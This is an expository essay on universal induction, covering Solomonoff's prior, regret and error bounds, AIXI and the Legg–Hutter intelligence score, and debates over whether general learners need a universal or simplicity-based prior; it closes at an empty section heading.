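# What Artificial General Intelligence Needs Beyond Universal Induction

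## Universal induction and the question of what else is needed

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published the first version in 1964. The theory treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data so far. Shorter programs get more weight, and the prediction is an average over all the programs that still fit the data. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the 1964 paper contained only a guess that the method was about as good as most others, and the optimality proofs came later, from Leonid Levin and from Solomonoff.

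In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined this predictor with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, to define an ideal agent called AIXI. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) described the ambition behind AIXI in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, writing that one may argue optimal intelligence is nothing more than optimal induction plus optimal decision making. On that view, prediction is a large part of intelligence. Whether the view is right depends on what universal induction provides and on what "intelligence" and "needed" mean, since people in this debate use both words in more than one way.

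### Programs as hypotheses

The data are a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time. Before each bit arrives, the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. Many other learning problems can be put in this form. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, turn classification into sequence prediction by writing each input before its label and scoring only the predictions of the labels.

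Past data alone never determine what comes next. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a typical intelligence-test question, which asks what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, from the rule $2k$. But the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58. Both rules fit the data perfectly, and the only reason to prefer the first is that it is simpler. So a general theory of prediction needs a definition of "simpler" that covers every possible rule, of which polynomials are only a small part.

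The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop will print it. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has high complexity. There are far more long strings than short programs, so for most long strings, no program much shorter than the string will print it.

Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to fix one. It does this by choosing a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Switching to a different machine changes complexities by a bounded amount, because the new machine can run any old program through an interpreter of fixed length. The change hardly matters for long data but can matter a great deal for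 short data, and how far this undermines the theory is disputed.

A hypothesis can also be probabilistic. "Each bit is 1 with probability one third" corresponds to a program that takes a string and computes its probability. In what follows, $\nu$ is a deterministic or probabilistic hypothesis, $\nu(x)$ is the probability under $\nu$ that the data begin with the string $x$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$.

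### Weights from program length

The universal prior gives each hypothesis the starting weight

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its weight. Rathmanner and Hutter see this weighting as reconciling two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits, since every computable hypothesis has a nonzero weight. It also follows Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, since the simplest hypotheses start with the most weight.

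If every bit string counted as a program, such weights could not serve as probabilities. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, so each length would contribute a total weight of one, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The standard remedy is to admit only a set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one. By Kraft's inequality, the weights in any such set add up to at most one. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves this with a picture. Each program corresponds to the stretch of the number line from 0 to 1 where the binary expansions start with that program. A program of $n$ bits gets a stretch of length $2^{-n}$. Since no program begins another, no two stretches overlap, so their lengths cannot add up to more than one.

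The universal predictor is then the weighted sum of all the hypotheses:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

After seeing $x$, the predicted probability that the next bit is $b$ is $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Each new bit multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit, and the weights are then rescaled. Hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight, and any that gave the observed bit zero probability have zero weight from then on.

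A second construction gives the same predictor, up to a constant factor. Suppose the reference machine's program is an endless series of fair coin flips, and $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with $x$. Any particular $n$-bit program comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so outputs with short programs are more probable.

This version also shows why $M$ is not quite a probability. Many programs print a few bits and then halt or run forever without printing more. Suppose that programs with a combined weight of 0.10 print output beginning 01. Of that weight, 0.06 belongs to programs that next print 0, 0.03 to programs that next print 1, and 0.01 to programs that never print again. Then $M(010) + M(011) = 0.09$, which is less than $M(01) = 0.10$. $M$ is therefore a *semimeasure*, a function whose value on the empty string is at most one and whose value on any string is at least the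 sum of its values on the two continuations.

No procedure can remove the silent programs beforehand, since it would have to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print again, which is a form of the halting problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, therefore treats the semimeasure as mainly a formal necessity. A computer cannot list all the computable probability measures and nothing else, but it can list the wider class of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and the universal mixture over this class is itself a member of it. However, $M$ is incomputable, because running more programs for longer gives better and better lower estimates but never a final value.

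### What a small weight costs

The guarantees all rest on a nearly trivial fact. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of the terms. So for every hypothesis $\nu$ in the mixture and every string $x$,

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

This property is *dominance*. To turn it into a guarantee about prediction one needs a way to score predictions, and the usual choice is *log loss*: a predictor that gave probability $p$ to the bit that occurred loses $\log_2 (1/p)$ bits. Certainty that turns out right costs nothing, a probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of one quarter costs two. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the losses add, and the total loss on a string $x$ is $\log_2 (1/\xi(x))$. Subtract the total loss of $\nu$ on the same string, and dominance gives

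$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x)} = \log_2 \frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

The left side is the mixture's *regret* against $\nu$. The right side depends only on the weight, not on the length of the sequence.

A mixture of just two hypotheses is small enough to work by hand. Let one be a fair coin, with weight 1023/1024. Let the other be strict alternation, 010101..., with weight 1/1024, which is $2^{-10}$. Now suppose the data really do alternate. The alternation hypothesis loses nothing, and the mixture gives the first $n$ bits the probability

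$$\xi(x) = \frac{1023}{1024}\, 2^{-n} + \frac{1}{1024}.$$

The second term never shrinks, so the total loss is at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. The table shows how the mixture changes through the sequence.

| Bits seen | Total loss of the mixture (bits) | Weight now on alternation | Probability given to the correct next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 4.96 | 0.030 | 0.515 |
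| 10 | 9.00 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 15 | 9.96 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| 20 | 9.999 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 10 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The mixture does little better than guessing on the first few bits and loses about one bit on each. By around the tenth bit, the evidence has offset the handicap, and after twenty, learning is nearly complete. A million further bits add less than two thousandths of a bit to the total loss.

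The guarantee also limits how far the mixture can fall behind a fair coin. Suppose the pattern breaks at bit 21. The mixture gave that outcome a probability of only about 0.0005, so it loses 11 bits on it. Its total loss over the 21 bits is then 21.0014 bits, compared with 21 for the coin. The mixture was about ten bits ahead before the break and is now behind by $\log_2 (1024/1023)$, exactly the maximum that the coin's weight allows.

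Under the universal prior, the bound on extra loss is $K(\nu)$, so the predictor loses at most 10,000 bits more than a hypothesis with a 10,000-bit program, however long the sequence is. This bound is uninformative for a sequence of 1,000 bits, since a predictor that always assigns probability one half loses only 1,000 bits. Over a billion bits, the extra loss is negligible. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the expected excess loss per symbol goes to zero because the bound does not depend on length. The same paper notes that the result concerns the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, not whether an internal representation keeps all the information that prediction requires.

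This derivation assumes nothing about where the data come from. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the regret bound holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence. This is possible because the bound is relative to the hypotheses in the mixture. If they all predict a sequence badly, the mixture may too.

### Solomonoff's error bound

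Solomonoff's own theorem goes further and says that the predictions approach the truth. For that there has to be a truth to approach, so the theorem assumes that the data come from some probability distribution $\mu$ and that $\mu$ is computable. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E} \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \big( M(b \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(b \mid x_{<t}) \big)^2 \;\le\; K(\mu) \ln 2 + O(1),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$, the expectation is over data from $\mu$, and the last term is a constant that depends on the reference machine. (Bauwens and Kuznetsov give half this figure, because they count the error on one of the two bit values only.)

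Given dominance, the proof is short. The universal predictor's regret against $\mu$, averaged over data generated by $\mu$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Dominance limits this divergence to about $K(\mu)$ bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives the remaining inequality, that the total squared error is at most $\ln 2$ times the divergence.

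If a source has a program of 100 bits, then, ignoring the constant, the expected squared errors add up to at most 69.3 over an infinite future. The expected number of steps with a squared error above 0.01 is therefore at most about 6,930. The bound does not determine when those steps occur. Rathmanner and Hutter state that a limit on the total implies nothing about any particular prediction.

The assumption about the source does not require the bits to be independent or the source's statistics to stay the same over time, and Rathmanner and Hutter call it very weak. Sterkenburg replies that it is still a restriction. Regarding it as harmless means holding that nature produces data only in computable ways, and that claim is hard to evaluate.

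A less obvious limitation is that the complexity in the bound belongs to the whole source, including parts that nobody wants to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is fairly simple, but any realistic distribution over video files would be enormously complex, so the standard bound is nearly useless. They also study sequences of arbitrary bits in which each bit is written twice, as in 00110000.... Earlier work had shown that the error on the repeated bits tends to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that it can do so slowly enough for the sum of the errors to be infinite, though the sum of the errors raised to any power above one stays finite. For a classification rule with a program of $k$ bits that runs within a fixed time limit, they obtain a bound on these sums of powers that grows only polynomially in $k$, however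 complicated the inputs are. So a simple pattern inside complicated data is learnable, but the guarantee is weaker than the main theorem suggests.

### From prediction to action

Hutter's 2000 paper classes sequence prediction and classification as passive problems, because the system's output does not influence the environment. It classes problems such as playing games or searching for the minimum of an unknown function as active, and these do not reduce to induction. In the search problem, each trial determines what the system finds out next, and Hutter shows that a greedy rule that tries to do best at every trial fails.

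In the standard framework for active problems, the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a number called the *reward*, and the cycle repeats. A *policy* gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, based on the history so far. An *environment* gives the probability of the next observation and reward, based on the same history and the action. Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads before they land. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, it is best always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are heavily biased, it may be better to guess zero or two, and a good player would eventually notice the bias and switch.

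Legg and Hutter use reward to specify an agent's goal. They wanted people to be able to direct agents to different tasks but could not assume that every agent understands language, so they chose the simplest possible signal of how well things are going. The agent always aims to collect reward, but what brings reward varies with the environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total reward can never exceed one, so they don't have to pick a discount rate to weigh sooner rewards against later ones. They define the value $V_\mu^\pi$ as the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$.

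This gives a formal meaning to general intelligence. Informally, Legg and Hutter take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

the expected reward summed over all computable environments of this kind, with the weights of the universal prior. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played championship chess, gets a very low score: chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner does better. Let it keep a table of which rewards followed which actions, choose the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time and act at random otherwise, and it will pick up some regularity almost everywhere. An agent that looks two steps ahead does better again, for example in a toy environment where climbing a slide earns nothing at first and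 sliding down then earns much more than resting at the bottom. AIXI, which chooses actions by expected reward under the universal mixture, attains the maximum by construction.

Like the prior it is built on, the score cannot be computed and depends on the reference machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats it as the leading member of a family of scores, one for each way of assigning non-negative weights to environments, so the ranking of agents depends on the weights.

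Most people who speak of artificial general intelligence mean human-level competence across cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching or exceeding a well-educated adult in both the range of cognitive skills and proficiency at each. The paper measures this on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, using tests that psychologists developed for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so it cannot be the standard that defines generality.

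The same system can rate very differently under the two meanings. Legg and Hutter concede that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and that a person's universal score might not be high compared with that of some learning algorithms. An agent could also do well across simple computable environments without being able to read. The two meanings also require different components, since reward is built into the formal score but a test battery contains no reward signal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that test-based definitions leave out autonomous agency and do not settle whether answering when prompted is enough. If it is, a system might qualify without pursuing anything over time.

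### Three senses of "needed"

Neither meaning specifies what must happen inside the agent. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and they deliberately list none. The claim that a general intelligence needs, for example, a world model or a goal of its own therefore requires a separate argument, and the kind of argument depends on what "needs" means.

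Saying that general intelligence needs a component can mean that every generally capable agent must have it. Proving this strict necessity requires an argument that covers all possible agents, including designs nobody has thought of. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example. Suppose a learner starts with no preference among the possible functions from inputs to outputs. After it observes some of the values, the functions that remain still split evenly over every possible value at each unseen input. Experience cannot supply the missing preference, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem of the same form. Any learner that extrapolates must therefore begin with some bias. They also argue that the only known answer to this regress comes from algorithmic information theory. This claim falls short of strict necessity, because there may be other answers that nobody has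 found.

"Needed" can also mean that a particular design uses the component. AIXI, for example, uses a universal mixture, a reward signal and a search over future actions. A theorem about AIXI can show that these parts together suffice for some result, but not that an agent without them would fail. The Rathmanner–Hutter formula of induction plus decision making is also a claim about what suffices, although people often quote such formulas as if they were lists of requirements.

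In the third, practical sense, a component is needed if no system that could actually be built can do without it. Real machines have finite memory and time, and guarantees for ideal predictors can weaken sharply under those limits. Suppose a trained predictor comes within $\eta$ bits of the ideal mixture in total expected log loss, averaged over the mixture's own data. Li and Teng show that in an environment of weight $w$, the bound on its error grows from order $\log (1/w)$ to order $\log (1/w) + \eta/w$, and they prove that this is tight up to constant factors. For $w = 2^{-10}$ and $\eta = 1$, the original term is 10 and the added term is 1,024. Averaged over environments according to the prior, the increase is only of order $\eta$. A builder who cares about a rare environment therefore needs something the ideal predictor does not, such as training data that target that environment.

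AIXI has unlimited computation by definition, so it has no need to use computation efficiently. If AIXI counts as an example of general intelligence, such efficiency cannot be a strict requirement, though every physical machine needs it. The universal prior, by contrast, is essential to AIXI's definition, but no physical machine can contain it exactly. Ebtekar and colleagues disagree with Sterkenburg about whether every general learner must have something like it.

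## Whether a general learner needs a universal prior

Sterkenburg agrees with Ebtekar and colleagues that every learner must begin with some bias, but they disagree about whether that bias can be universal. Sterkenburg thinks there is no universal learner, and that every real learner has a bias that suits some situations and fails in others.

### What three observations leave open

A simple counting argument shows why a learner needs a bias. Suppose a function assigns one of $k$ values to each of $n$ inputs, and a learner has seen the values at $m$ of them. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations, and at any unseen input, $k^{n-m-1}$ of them take each possible value. This is a simple No Free Lunch theorem, one of a family of results showing that a learner can beat chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others.

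Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate it with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers. The learner sees $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and has to predict $f(0)$. There are $19^{16}$ candidates left, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers has $19^{15}$ of them behind it. Most people would guess 0, from the rule $f_1(x) = x$. But the rule

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

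fits just as well, since the product is zero at all three observed inputs, and it predicts 9.

The textbook reason for preferring $f_1$, that it belongs to a small class, applies equally to $f_2$. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less in this setting, enough to fit three points in many ways, but only 361 straight lines, so a line that fits is less likely to fit by luck. But the family $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$ also has 361 members, including $f_2$. The standard measures of a class's flexibility do not distinguish the two families. Ebtekar and colleagues show that adding any fixed function to every member of a class leaves one such measure, Rademacher complexity, unchanged. Low degree is not a general criterion either, because rounding $x$ down to a multiple of ten is a simple rule that no polynomial of low degree follows.

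Statistical techniques don't help. A Bayesian who gives every function equal weight ends up with a probability of 1/19 for each answer. A frequentist might draw candidate functions at random and keep the first that passes a test on some held-out inputs, but that function's answers on all other inputs will still be random.

Experience with earlier problems doesn't help either. If every possible function has a number, then the number of the function that answers problem $i$ is itself a function of $i$, so the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues turn this into a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function on the 19 numbers, and each day the creatures that get that day's input wrong die. After three days, with inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors are all right about those inputs. If the first population contained every function equally often,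 only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day, the same as if there had been no earlier selection.

However, the count does not show that the bias has to be universal, so the case for a universal prior needs a further argument. The count covers all logically possible functions, but a learner only has to cope with the ones it meets. If those were all straight lines, a learner that considered only straight lines would do very well, and would learn faster than one that also considered other functions.

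### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues concede that appealing to simplicity is not enough. For any prior, there is a code that gives the most probable strings the shortest descriptions, so "prefer what is simple" can describe any preference. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they instead consider which methods are accessible. A learner cannot expect to match a predictor whose code happens to contain next year's sports results, but it can realistically aim to do not much worse than any predictor one could obtain.

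What a learner can access depends on what it already has. For example, one could pass on the text of *Hamlet* by copying it out in full, or by sending a compressed file to someone with the software to open it. A one-line download command is shorter still, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. A learner's *information vantage point* is all the information it already has. To formalise this, Ebtekar and colleagues give the reference machine $U$ an extra read-only tape, the *oracle*, which holds a string $q$, such as a snapshot of the whole web. Then $M^q(x)$ is the probability that $U$ prints output beginning with $x$ when it can read $q$ and its program is chosen by coin flips. A long piece of software gets a large weight if a short command can fetch it from $q$.

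Now take a rival predictor with code $p$, which gives the data probability $\mu_p(x)$. The information that $p$ holds about $x$, beyond what is in $q$, is

$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p \oplus q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

where $p \oplus q$ means that the machine can read both strings. This is the number of bits of log loss that access to $p$ would save someone who already has $q$. The main result, Theorem 3 in the paper, is that

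$$\log_2 \frac{1}{M^q(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu_p(x)} \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + O(1),$$

with a constant that depends only on $U$. The proof is another use of dominance. A universal predictor that can read $p$ can also run it, so it gives $x$ at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives. Letting it read $q$ as well costs at most another fixed factor. Hence $\mu_p(x)$ is at most a constant times $M^{p \oplus q}(x)$, and dividing by $M^q(x)$ and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

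Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips and the rival's code contains a copy of the first 200. The rival's loss is 800 bits and that of $M^q$ is about 1,000. The 200-bit difference is the information about the data in the rival's code. The older bound on regret, the length of the rival's program, can be much looser. For example, a rival might use an endless supply of random bits unrelated to the data. If those bits count as code, the program is infinitely long and the older bound is useless. The new bound stays small because the bits hold no information about $x$.

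A companion theorem limits anyone's ability to build a better rival. A program of $r$ bits, with access to $q$ and to random bits, can write code that on average holds at most about $r$ bits of new information about $x$. If engineers are physical systems that a computer could in principle simulate, the same limit applies to every predictor they could design from what they know. On average, their designs can't add much information about $x$ beyond what they already have.

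Like the older regret bound, the theorem holds even for data that an adversary picks, whereas Solomonoff's error bound holds only for a computable source. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that what we know limits which rivals we can build, but not how complex the source may be.

Like any regret bound, the theorem does not show that $M^q$ predicts well, and it applies only to log loss. Suppose instead that a predictor must guess each bit and loses one point per mistake. An adversary with access to $M^q$ could always choose the opposite bit, making $M^q$ wrong every time. One of the trivial rules "always 0" and "always 1" would then be right at least half the time, although neither contains any real information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a modified bound covers such cases but have not proved one.

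Predictions also depend on whether the past data are in the sequence itself or on the oracle tape. After $n$ zeros in the sequence, the predicted probability of a 1 tends to zero as $n$ grows. If the zeros are on the oracle tape instead and prediction starts afresh, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number, however large $n$ is. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new episode, but the bound on total regret then grows with the number of episodes.

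The theorem makes a strong case that $M^q$ is good enough for a general learner, but a weaker case that the learner needs it. It shows that a user of $M^q$ could gain little by switching to any accessible alternative. A learner without a universal prior will do much worse than $M^q$ on some sequences, but the theorem doesn't show that those sequences ever occur. Ebtekar and colleagues also mention several other constructions that dominate every computable predictor, and say they chose Solomonoff's for simplicity.

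### No computable predictor learns every computable sequence

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's project of developing a formal method of inductive inference. Putnam argued that such a method should be computable and should eventually pick up every computable pattern, but no method can do both. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

For any computable predictor $p$, we can build a computable sequence in which $p$ never gives the next bit a probability above one half. At each step, we run $p$ on the bits so far and add a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to one. The sequence is computable because a program can build it by running $p$. The log loss of $p$ is therefore at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that runs the construction has zero loss.

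Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives the next bit a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ of being 1 after $n$ bits, of which $s$ were ones. This probability starts at one half, and the construction writes 0 whenever there is a tie. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the construction writes the less likely bit, 1. This creates another tie, so it writes 0 again. The probability of 1 is now 2/5, so it writes 1. The resulting sequence is 010101..., the same alternation that a mixture of just two hypotheses learned within about twenty bits. One could repair Laplace's rule by adding alternation as a hypothesis, but the repaired predictor is also computable, so another sequence defeats it.

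The universal mixture learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. Moving to semimeasures seemed to avoid this problem by using a method from the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program $F(i, x)$ could run the $i$-th function on a list of all computable functions that always return an answer. Then $g(x) = F(x,x) + 1$ would also belong on the list, but it would differ from every function there, which is a contradiction. If the list may include functions that sometimes run forever, the contradiction disappears, because $F(x,x)$ may have no value, and then $g(x)$ has none either. A universal program exists for this wider class. Similarly, the class of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below contains a universal member, $M$.

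But a prediction is a ratio, $M(xb)/M(x)$. Estimates of the numerator and denominator only rise, while their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate the predictions from below. Suppose one could. Since $M$ learns the sequence of all ones, its probability for a further 1 eventually exceeds one half, and the rising estimates would confirm this. We could then write ones up to a place where they do, write a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but $M$ gives a probability below one half to each of its infinitely many zeros, which contradicts the fact that $M$ learns every computable sequence.

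This leaves a program whose estimates converge on each prediction, with no indication of how close they are. Anyone who has to act on a prediction needs a rule for when to stop. A computable rule makes the resulting predictor computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it, and nobody can follow a rule that isn't computable. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the mathematics and treat $M^q$ as an idealisation. They add that a sequence that defeats $M^q$ is no practical threat, because generating it would require waiting for the slowest programs of each length to halt, and that time grows faster than any computable function. Real learners don't have this protection, because a sequence that defeats a computable predictor takes only about as long to generate as the predictor takes to run.

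A builder might instead aim for a computable predictor that learns all the *simple* computable sequences. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$ bits. Legg's predictors predict a specific next bit rather than giving probabilities, have unlimited time and memory, and count as learning a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes. For any such predictor, a program made of the predictor plus a short wrapper can generate a sequence the predictor fails to learn, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself.

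A predictor of roughly that size is also enough. Legg builds one that stores a single number of about $n$ bits, the count of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until that many have printed beyond the data seen so far, then predicts using one whose output matches the data.

Legg concluded that universal induction has no elegant computable counterpart, and extended the conclusion to agents that learn from reward. Any consistent formal system for mathematics also has a complexity limit, probably on the order of 1,000 bits. For each complexity above that limit, some predictors learn all sequences of that complexity, but the system contains no proof that any particular predictor does. If it did, a short program could search through all proofs, find that one and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description,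 which is ruled out by the lower bound on such predictors' complexity.

These results may matter less in practice than they seem to. Legg also proves that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose $n$th bit, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. The sequences that require complex predictors therefore take too much computation to generate in practice. If the regularities in the world take little computation, the earlier results do not rule out a compact general learner. The small predictor is not a usable one, however, because it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps.

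### Whether simplicity does the work

In Solomonoff's theory, dominance guarantees success on every computable source, and it requires only positive weights, not larger weights for shorter programs. Sterkenburg therefore disagrees with the many people who read the theory as a vindication of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem that three constructions yield exactly the same class of predictors: feeding fair coin flips to universal machines, feeding them flips of a biased coin, and taking mixtures with any computable positive weights. With a biased coin, a program's probability depends on how many ones it contains as well as on its length, so a shorter program is not necessarily more probable.

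The bound on regret against a hypothesis depends on its weight, so the choice of weights affects which patterns the predictor learns quickly. On an infinite list of hypotheses, any weights with a finite sum must become small for most of them, but the list can be in any order that a program can produce. Putting short programs first is a good choice if the patterns that occur in the world have short programs in the chosen language, which depends on both the world and the language.

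The usual defence of program length as an objective measure is the *invariance theorem*. For any two reference machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

The constant $c$ is the length of the interpreter that runs $V$'s programs on $U$, so the choice of machine hardly matters for long data.

Sterkenburg points out that this works only if one fixes the machines first. If one fixes the string first and then picks two machines, the difference between its two complexities can be anything at all. An artificial machine shows what this can do to prediction. Let the machine check whether its program begins with a certain 10,000-bit password. If so, it runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would, and if not, it just copies the rest to the output. This machine is universal, so all the theorems hold for it. Its prior for a string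 of $n$ bits is

$$M'(x) = \big(1 - 2^{-10{,}000}\big)\, 2^{-n} + 2^{-10{,}000}\, M(x),$$

which is a fair coin plus a minute trace of the ordinary prior $M$. On the sequence 010101..., it would keep predicting at close to one half for about the first 10,000 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, that a universal prior can spread its probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any given length. A predictor at least recovers once it has enough data, whereas an agent with a bad machine may never take the actions that would correct it.

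Averaging over universal machines still leaves an arbitrary choice, which is now the prior over those machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* puts a prior on all the universal machines and proves that the result is the ordinary universal prior of some single machine.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer by appealing to the observer's vantage point. Someone with a more suitable machine can put an interpreter for it on the oracle tape, where a short pointer can reach it. They suggest that all observers share a minimal reference machine that keeps the constants small, and that $q$ contain all the differences between them. Formally this changes little. They note that one could instead build any finite $q$ into the machine and get classical universal induction on a different machine. It does change the reason for the choice, because what an observer has access to is a matter of fact, not taste.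 This removes much of the arbitrariness, but it also gives up the idea that simplicity is a sign of truth. An observer with misleading resources will favour misleading predictors, though nobody in that position could have done much better.

Other parts of learning theory have the same dispute. Some people support the razor by citing results about "Occam algorithms" from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* replies to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who argued that these results rely on an unstated assumption about the hypothesis spaces and constructed an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses. If a guarantee depends only on how few hypotheses the learner considers, a few complex ones work as well as a few simple ones, as with the 361 cubics above. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*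 (2023) describes a more modest defence by the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who argues that always choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence makes inquiry more efficient, and that this may be the only non-circular justification of the razor.

### The weakest hypothesis against the shortest

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) proposes choosing the *weakest* hypothesis, meaning the one that rules out the least. A short hypothesis such as "All things are blue crabs" can rule out almost everything, and a long one may rule out nothing.

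In Bennett's framework, a designer fixes a finite vocabulary of yes-or-no facts. A statement is a set of facts that can hold together. Its length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain it. A hypothesis is valid for a task if it picks out exactly the right answers to the task's questions. Suppose a learner knows the answers to a small task and wants a hypothesis that is also valid for a larger task that includes it. Bennett argues that if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely, the weakest hypothesis that is valid for the small task is the most likely to be valid for the larger one. In the proof, each extra statement that a hypothesis allows outside the small task doubles the number of larger tasks it fits. The weakest hypothesis need not be the shortest. In one example, two hypotheses are valid for the same small task, but the one with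 one fact leaves two full descriptions open and the one with two facts leaves four.

Bennett then compared the two criteria on binary arithmetic. Each example was a string of eight bits, four of input followed by four of output, which gives 16 strings for addition and 16 for multiplication. In each trial the program hid one bit position, drew a random sample of the 16 strings for training, and computed the weakest and the shortest valid hypotheses from that sample. A hypothesis succeeded only if it recovered all 16 strings exactly. The success rates below are from 75 to 256 trials for each sample size.

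| Training examples | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Bennett summarises this as a success rate between 1.1 and 5 times as high. Both ends of that range come from the trials with six examples, where successes were rare. The low end compares 11 per cent with 10, a difference well within the margin of error, and the high end compares 5 per cent with 1. The results with 14 examples are more convincing. For addition, the rates differ by 44 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each.

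The experiment is weaker evidence against universal induction than against choosing the shortest formula. It measured length in a logic of eight bits, which has no concept of addition, whereas a typical programming language can express addition in one line. Universal induction also averages over all the hypotheses that fit instead of picking one. The theorem's assumption that all tasks are equally likely is relative to the vocabulary, so the designer's choice of vocabulary acts as the bias. Bennett notes that another criterion may do better on particular tasks.

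Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, offers an explanation for why short hypotheses so often do well if length is the wrong criterion. If the vocabulary contained every possible fact, every hypothesis would be equivalent to some single fact, so all hypotheses would be equally short and length would carry no information about which ones generalise. Real vocabularies are finite, and Bennett argues that a process that favours versatility, such as natural selection, will tend to give weak constraints short forms. Short hypotheses then generalise well without their shortness being the cause. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point when they say that evolution, education and culture enrich the vantage point of later learners. In both accounts, short descriptions are a good guide because of how the language developed.

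### Explaining generalisation and implementing universal induction

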